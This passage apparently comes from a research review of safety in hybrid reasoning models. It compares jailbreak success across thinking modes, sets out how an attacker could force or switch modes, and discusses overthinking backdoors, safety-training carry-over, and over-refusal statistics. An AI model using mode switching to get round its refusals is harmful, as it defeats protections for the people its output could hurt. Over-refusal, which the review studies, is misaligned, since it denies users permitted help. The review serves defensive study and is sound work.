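- MoreThink keeps the model thinking by replacing the closing marker whenever the model writes it, up to ten times or until the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

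The prompts were 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged safe.

| Model | StrongREJECT: default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink | WildJailbreak: default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
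| 7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 | 48.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 52.0 |
| 14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| 32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 | 57.2 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 58.8 |
| 70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |

Skipping the reasoning trace gave the best or joint-best safety result in all 12 comparisons, so an attacker who forced these models to stop thinking would have made them much safer.

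Having no trace to judge may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Jiang and colleagues judged the traces and answers of the R1 models separately, this time including the full-size R1. With normal thinking, 36.5% of replies to StrongREJECT had an unsafe final answer, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. The 36.5% alone is far above the 0.3 to 4.8% of ZeroThink replies judged unsafe. On WildJailbreak, 43.0% of final answers were unsafe with normal thinking, compared with 1.2 to 10.8% of ZeroThink replies.

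It is less clear why skipping the trace helped so much. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety "instinct" that long reasoning can override. Ri and colleagues cite research consistent with this idea. It found that poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong internal tendency to refuse for most of the trace, but lost it near the end. But *SAFECHAIN* does not report over-refusal rates for the three strategies. The models had no official non-thinking mode, so some of the safe replies could have come from a general reluctance or inability to answer in an unfamiliar format.

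A later paper, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), found a smaller benefit when it tested ZeroThink and LessThink against jailbreaks on reasoning models that accept images. ZeroThink lowered the average attack success rate from 44.0% to 31.1%, but accuracy on a visual math test fell from 63.5% to 54.4%. LessThink did about as well on safety and slightly worse on accuracy. The study used a stricter measure than *SAFECHAIN*, counting an attack as successful if any of three replies had harmful content in its trace or answer.

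The paper's own method, SafeThink, leaves thinking on. A monitor scores each reasoning step, and when a step looks unsafe, the software replaces it with a short reminder to think safely. This reduced the average attack success rate to 5.3% with almost no loss of accuracy, and intervening in the first one to three steps was enough. If the method works as well on hybrid models, operators could make them safer without turning thinking off.

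Turning thinking off usually makes Qwen3 hybrids safer too, but only by a few percentage points on plain requests, compared with the 40 or more that ZeroThink added for the distilled models on StrongREJECT. Claude models generally become less safe without thinking. Struppek and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b that skipping the reasoning trace can also help an attacker who writes the start of the model's answer.

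### Forcing a model to think

An attacker would do better to force thinking on for most Qwen3 models, since Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with thinking at all four sizes they tested. Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, also found that language models became more responsive to malicious requests in thinking mode. But Gao and colleagues found that thinking made the mid-sized Qwen3 models safer.

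Forcing thinking on is also harder than forcing it off, at least on Qwen3, because users' commands can't turn it on when the operator has disabled it. An attacker who can write the start of the reply could open a new trace there, but planting harmful text directly is usually a stronger attack. Anyone can still ask the model to reason step by step in its answer, which produces some of the same text without a trace but may affect harmful compliance differently.

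Attackers can also make a model think for longer. Hu and colleagues describe "overthinking" backdoors, whose triggers make the model write excessively long traces. The obvious harm is extra cost and delay. In *SAFECHAIN*, using MoreThink to lengthen the distilled R1 models' thinking raised the share of safe replies in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 31.6 points. But those models were already thinking, so the tests are weak evidence about what happens when an attacker forces a hybrid model to start thinking.

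### The worst case over both modes

An operator who picks the safer of the two modes gets that mode's attack success rate only if the attacker can't change the mode. Suppose the attacker can choose the mode freely. Let a be the share of prompts on which an attack succeeds with thinking on, b the share with thinking off, and c the share on which it succeeds in both modes.

An attacker who must choose one mode for every prompt will choose the weaker one and succeed on max(a, b) of them. An attacker who can try each prompt in both modes succeeds on

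a + b − c

This is at least max(a, b), because c can't be larger than either a or b, and at most a + b, which it reaches if no prompt works in both modes.

Claude Opus 4's best scores on StrongREJECT were 2.24% with thinking and 18.21% without it. An attacker who could choose the mode would therefore succeed on between 18.21% and 20.45% of prompts. If the test had 313 prompts, as the percentages suggest, that is 57 to 64 prompts. For an operator who relied on thinking mode, an attacker's ability to turn it off would raise the success rate at least eightfold. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic has programmers control the mode through a setting, and users can't switch it by typing a command.

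The overlap matters more when the two rates are similar. The next table describes three hypothetical models, each tested on 100 harmful prompts. For all three, attacks succeed on 12 prompts with thinking and on 20 without it.

| Invented model | Succeeds in both modes | Only with thinking | Only without thinking | In neither mode | In at least one mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 8 | 80 | 20 |
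| B | 5 | 7 | 15 | 73 | 27 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 20 | 68 | 32 |

An attacker who can try both modes succeeds 60% more often against C than against A, but the three models would look identical in a paper that reported only the rate for each mode.

Latif and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many prompts a real model answers unsafely in at least one mode. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 325 of 1,626 prompts with thinking on, 28 more than with it off. For the reported p-value of 0.0535, the modes must have disagreed on about 195 prompts, with roughly 112 answered unsafely only with thinking on and 84 only with it off. Adding those 84 to the 325 gives about 409 prompts, or 25%, compared with 20% for thinking mode alone and 18% for non-thinking mode alone.

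Some of that increase would probably appear even if the mode stayed the same, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, as VibeThinker-3B did. To isolate the effect of switching, a tester would need to compare one attempt in each mode with two attempts in the same mode.

By this estimate, Qwen3-8B is safer with the hard switch, which disables thinking in the template and stops mode commands from working. The attack success rate then stays near 18% for a single attempt. If thinking is on and users can type mode commands, an attacker can try both modes and succeed about 25% of the time. An operator who needs thinking can filter out the commands, which should bring the rate back to about 20%.

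## Whether safety training in one mode carries over to the other

An attacker who can choose the mode will choose the weaker one, so a hybrid model needs to refuse reliably in both. A developer can write safety examples for each mode, or train in one mode and hope refusals carry over to the other. No published study appears to have fully tested whether they do, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

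### The missing experiment

In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher would train three copies of a hybrid model, such as Qwen3-8B, on the same requests. The first copy would learn refusals after a reasoning trace, the second would learn direct refusals after an empty trace, and the third would learn from an equal mixture of both. The researcher would then test the copies and the original model in both modes, on harmful and harmless requests.

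If the "drop" is the fall in attack success rate compared with the original model, the carry-over from thinking to non-thinking mode would be

carry-over = (drop with thinking off after training on traces) ÷ (drop with thinking off after training on direct refusals)

A value of 1 would mean that training in thinking mode protects non-thinking mode as well as direct training does, and 0 would mean that it gives no protection.

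In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested Qwen3-8B in both modes and then trained it for safety in several ways, but they reported the trained models' scores only for thinking mode, so their results don't show whether the improvement carried over to non-thinking mode. They used AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and a model that scores the safety of replies from 0 to 1. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 on questions about deception with thinking off and 0.71 with it on. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 curated safety traces, raised the average score in thinking mode from 0.73 to 0.78, and reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised it to 0.81.

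The closest substitutes for a direct test are two studies that trained models on direct refusals and then let them think during testing. Measurements of a model's internal state are less direct evidence because they show what the modes have in common but not what training changes. Evidence that distillation reduced safety in both modes is weaker still because most of the models involved have no official non-thinking mode.

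### Direct refusals tested with thinking available

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 refusals of jailbreak prompts and 100 answers to harmless requests. In one version, every refusal was the same short apology after an empty reasoning trace. In other versions, the refusals followed a written trace. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) shows that Qwen3's non-thinking mode also puts an empty trace before its answers.

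The researchers attacked each model with 50 AdvBench questions in three forms: unchanged, rewritten to be persuasive, and repeatedly revised by another language model in response to the target's replies. The table gives the average attack success rate, the over-refusal rate on 150 harmless prompts, and the average score on three mathematics and coding tests, all as percentages. "Traces" is the version for which the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to assess the risk in its trace and refuse without looking for another way to fulfil the request.

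| Model | Attack success: original | Traces | Direct | Over-refusal: original | Traces | Direct | Reasoning: original | Traces | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 6.7 | 63.3 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 6.0 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 47.2 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 80.0 | 76.6 | 66.8 |
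| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 54.4 |

On Qwen3-14B, the only hybrid model tested, training on direct refusals worked better than training on refusals with reasoning traces. It reduced successful attacks from 90 out of 150 to 2, and over-refusal rose only slightly. On the distilled models, training on direct refusals either had no effect or prevented just under half of the successful attacks.

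Qwen3-14B's safety training in non-thinking mode appears to carry over almost completely to thinking mode, probably because it taught the model to skip thinking on harmful requests rather than to refuse after thinking. Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained this way writes an empty trace when it recognises a harmful request, but may think and then comply when it fails to recognise one. A proper test of carry-over would make the model think first, for example by starting its trace with a few neutral words.

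This training also lowered Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its mathematics scores barely changed. The model may have started skipping its trace on programming problems too, but the researchers don't report how often it did.

Training on reasoning traces doesn't guarantee safety in thinking mode either. Training Qwen3-14B on ordinary safe replies from DeepSeek-R1 lowered its attack success rate only from 60% to 58%. In many of the traces, DeepSeek-R1 firmly rejected the harmful request but considered playing along with its harmless framing, such as a fictional persona. In a smaller test on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing these examples lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. An experiment on carry-over would therefore need good examples for both modes, because poor data could otherwise look like poor carry-over.

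In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison. They removed the reasoning traces from the refusals in their training data but kept them in the answers to harmless requests. Their safety average combines harmful-reply rates on three test sets with an over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Refusals with traces | Refusals without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
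| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

The distilled 7B model again gained nothing from direct refusals, while the Qwen3 model gained slightly more from them than from refusals with traces. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning may become unstable when it has to think about harmless requests but not harmful ones. Qwen3 had already learned to switch between thinking and answering directly, which could explain why direct refusals worked better for it. But the evidence for this pattern comes from two Qwen3 models, and Lee and colleagues present the 0.6B result as an exception.

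Evidence from models that accept images is similar but less precise. *Think in Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning such models on safety data without reasoning traces made them give very brief refusals and sometimes miss less obvious dangers in requests.

### Why refusals might carry over

Both modes use the same weights, so training in one mode can change behavior in the other. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning habits from thinking mode, such as self-checking, also appeared in non-thinking answers. Refusals might carry over in the same way.

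A stronger argument is that whether the model refuses may be largely determined before it writes any reasoning. Ri and colleagues studied four thinking models, including Qwen3-8B. They recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers from its final layer, at the first token of the reasoning trace. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the final answer would be a refusal, and tested it on requests not used in training.

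The classifiers' accuracy, measured by AUROC, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to a randomly chosen request that it answered. A similar classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information that predicted refusal was in the model's internal state rather than in the token it wrote.

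The classifiers apparently did more than separate harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC was higher, at 0.90 to 0.97, when Ri and colleagues pooled the two kinds of request, so the lower range seems to describe how well the classifiers predicted refusals within each kind.

The signal also appeared before the trace began. Classifiers trained at 20 positions in the prompt were weak through most of the request but improved sharply near its end. In Qwen3, the input is identical in both modes up to the trace markers. A language model's internal state at any point depends only on the text so far, so Qwen3's state at the end of this shared input must be the same in both modes. Training that strengthened a refusal signal there would make it available with thinking on or off.

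The model could still use that signal differently in each mode. Ri and colleagues trained their classifiers to predict only what happened after thinking. Only one of their four models, Qwen3-8B, has an official non-thinking mode, and testing its classifier on non-thinking answers would be an easy next step. The classifier also shows only that the signal predicts refusals, not that it causes them. The signal might just reflect how suspicious the request looks, for example.

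Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and had the model write eight answers from each partial trace. Even when they kept only the first 20% of the trace, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. They disagreed less than they would have if every partial trace had led to a 95-to-5 split between refusing and not refusing. But the experiment didn't test earlier cuts, so reasoning in the first fifth of the trace could still change the outcome.

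Their finding that turning thinking on left the majority decision unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts is also weaker evidence for carry-over than it looks. A model that complies with nearly everything in both modes will mostly make the same decisions in each, even if few of its refusals overlap. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of their harmful prompts and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones.

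### Why refusals might not carry over

In non-thinking mode, the chance of a refusal depends on the request and an empty trace:

P(refusal | request, empty trace)

In thinking mode, it is an average over all the traces that the model might write:

Σ P(trace | request) × P(refusal | request, trace)

Training on direct refusals makes the model more likely to refuse without a trace, but it includes no examples of refusing after a long one. With thinking on, the model could still reason its way into answering, as in the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues found. Training on safe traces makes such traces more likely, but the trace is always empty with thinking off, so non-thinking mode benefits only if the training also changes how the model answers without one. The fix that Mao and colleagues propose could fail in non-thinking mode for this reason, since it changes how the model reasons after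 it notices the danger.

The source of the training text may also matter. Ri and colleagues found that training on safety traces written by other models made the early refusal signal harder to detect, lowering AUROC by 0.11, while training on a model's own traces largely preserved it. If both modes rely on this signal, training on a model's own traces might carry over better between them, but nobody has tested this.

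Even within one mode, the same safety data can help one model much more than another. Jia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of a distilled 7B model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, and its text was more predictable to the distilled model, which had already learned from R1's traces. Granite was also safer to begin with, so it had less room to improve. Direct refusals could be similarly mismatched to a model that usually thinks first.

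Separating the modes more cleanly would probably reduce carry-over. In Wang and colleagues' split model, safety training with thinking on could affect non-thinking mode only through the parts the modes share. Incomplete separation, which they see as a flaw, might help refusals carry over.

### Reasoning training can weaken both modes

Harmful effects of training may also carry over between modes. Li and colleagues compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the models they started from, and concluded that training on R1's traces generally weakened safety both with and without thinking.

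The largest drop in safety that Li and colleagues describe was in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With text imitating the start of a reasoning trace added to the user's prompt, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% afterward. The original model had no thinking mode, so these figures don't compare two modes of a model with the same weights. Li and colleagues also don't specify which mode of the distilled model produced the 58.6%.

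If distillation on traces weakens refusals even when the trace is empty, training in one mode has affected the other. But the damage in non-thinking mode may depend on the type of prompt. When Jiang and colleagues forced an empty trace on the distilled 70B model, 99.7% of its replies to StrongREJECT's harmful requests were safe. Distillation may leave direct refusals mostly intact but make them easier to overcome with added text, which would reconcile the results.

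Li and colleagues found that distillation also made two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, more resistant to the added text in both modes. On SorryBench in thinking mode, the stronger version of this attack succeeded on 9.0% of prompts against the distilled Qwen3-8B, compared with 16.1% against Alibaba's own version. The Qwen2.5-32B result is less surprising, because that model started from a base version without instruction training and had fewer refusals to lose.

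Li and colleagues suggest that results depend on the proportions of safety, reasoning and other data used in training. A developer who adds reasoning data might therefore need to add safety data too, but the comparison doesn't show whether the safety data should cover one mode or both.

### Three ways to restore safety

Researchers have developed several methods for making reasoning models safe again. Three of them train different parts of the reply, so their safety gains might carry over to non-thinking mode to different degrees.

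| Method | What the model learns from | Part of the reply trained | Published over-refusal test | Published test with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | Its own safe traces and answers | Trace and answer | Yes | None known |
| SafePath | A fixed eight-token opening | Start of the trace | Yes | None known |
| ESPG | Scores for replies to 30 prompts | Trace and answer | No | None known |

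ThinkSafe (Lee and colleagues) uses the model's existing ability to recognise harm. It adds an instruction before each harmful request, saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model writes a reasoning trace and a refusal, and Llama Guard filters out unsafe replies. The model answers harmless requests as usual, and those answers go through the same filter. ThinkSafe then trains the model on the remaining replies without the added instruction, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests without being told to.

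The researchers also give a mathematical reason for using the model's own replies. Let p be the model's original distribution of replies to a request, α the probability that a reply passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the replies that pass. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For any distribution r that contains only replies that pass the filter:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

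The first term is the same for every r, and the second is zero only when r = p⁺. The model's own filtered replies are therefore the safe training target that changes the model least, which should help preserve its reasoning. For harmful requests, the added instruction moves the replies somewhat away from this target. The result applies to each prompt separately, so it guarantees nothing about non-thinking mode, where the prompt contains an empty trace.

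SafePath makes a much smaller change, training the model to start its reasoning about harmful requests with a short reminder to think about safety first and leaving the rest of the trace untrained. *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports that this reduced harmful replies by up to 90.0% and blocked 83.3% of jailbreak attempts on R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Lee and colleagues found much less benefit when they tested SafePath. The next table shows their average percentage of harmful replies across HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the percentage of over-refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts.

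| Model | Harmful: original | SafePath | ThinkSafe | Over-refusal: original | SafePath | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 | 60.2 | 37.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 46.6 | 22.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 29.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 27.1 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 52.0 | 49.7 | 24.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

ThinkSafe removed about four fifths of the harmful replies from the two larger Qwen3 models, with little over-refusal and no loss of average reasoning ability. SafePath had almost no effect on any model. It also seems the least likely of the three to carry over to non-thinking mode, which has no reasoning trace to hold the reminder.

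ESPG, from Latif and colleagues, avoids the usual calculation of gradients. In each round, it creates 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and scores their replies. It then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well:

new weights = weights + α × (estimated improvement) − αλ × (weights − original weights)

Here α sets the size of each step and λ controls how strongly the last term pulls the model back towards its original weights. Claude Opus scores the replies. For a harmful request, the safety of the answer counts for 75% of the score and the safety of the trace for 25%. If there is no trace, the answer counts for 100%, so the method could also train non-thinking mode.

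The researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, the small reasoning model that often failed to finish its traces under greedy decoding, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Its rate of unsafe replies, with the trace and answer judged together, fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built on. It solved only one fewer of 200 mathematics problems than before the training. When the training did not pull the model towards its original weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%.

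Latif and colleagues included a safety instruction in the system prompt during training and removed it for the test. The improvement persisted without the instruction, which is a little encouraging for carry-over between modes. But removing an instruction is very different from leaving the reasoning trace empty, and the researchers tested only with reasoning enabled. The result also comes from a single training run, and the same Opus model scored both the training and the main test. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test over-refusal.

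### How much of the improvement is over-refusal

Ri and colleagues tested several safety methods on harder prompts and found that most of them mainly made models refuse more. The table gives attack success and over-refusal rates in percent. The "SafePath reminder" version uses no training, and software instead inserts the reminder at the start of the trace. RAPO trains a model to scale the amount of safety analysis in its trace to the risk of the request.

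| Method | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal | gpt-oss-20b: attack success | gpt-oss-20b: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| SafePath reminder | 68.2 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 67.5 |

STAR-1 made Qwen3-8B refuse far more often and gpt-oss-20b refuse far less often. RAPO made gpt-oss-20b worse on both measures.

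The d′ measure used earlier for Claude can show whether a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often. For Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe raised d′ only from about 0.4 to 0.6, while RAPO raised it to 0.8 and STAR-1 lowered it to 0.3. Most of ThinkSafe's apparent safety gain on these prompts therefore came from refusing both harmful and harmless requests more often. These values are not directly comparable with Haiku 4.5's d′ of 3.8 on Anthropic's prompts, because Ri and colleagues chose harmful prompts that models often fail on.

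Different prompts probably also explain much of the disagreement over how often ThinkSafe makes models refuse harmless requests. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' test, XSTest, but 44.6% of those in Ri and colleagues' test. The original model also refused more in the second test (6.0% against 0.4%), which suggests that those prompts looked more suspicious. XSTest's harmless prompts may be too easy to reveal this problem.

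Including harmless examples in the training data reduces over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, over-refusal on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose as high as 54.7%, compared with at most 12% when they included them. Leaving them out lowered attack success by only a few points.

Over-refusal could carry over between modes, just as refusals of harmful requests might. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B already refuses more harmless requests with thinking off than with it on. If safety training in thinking mode makes the model more cautious in both modes, it could end up over-refusing more in non-thinking mode, even though none of the safety examples used that mode.
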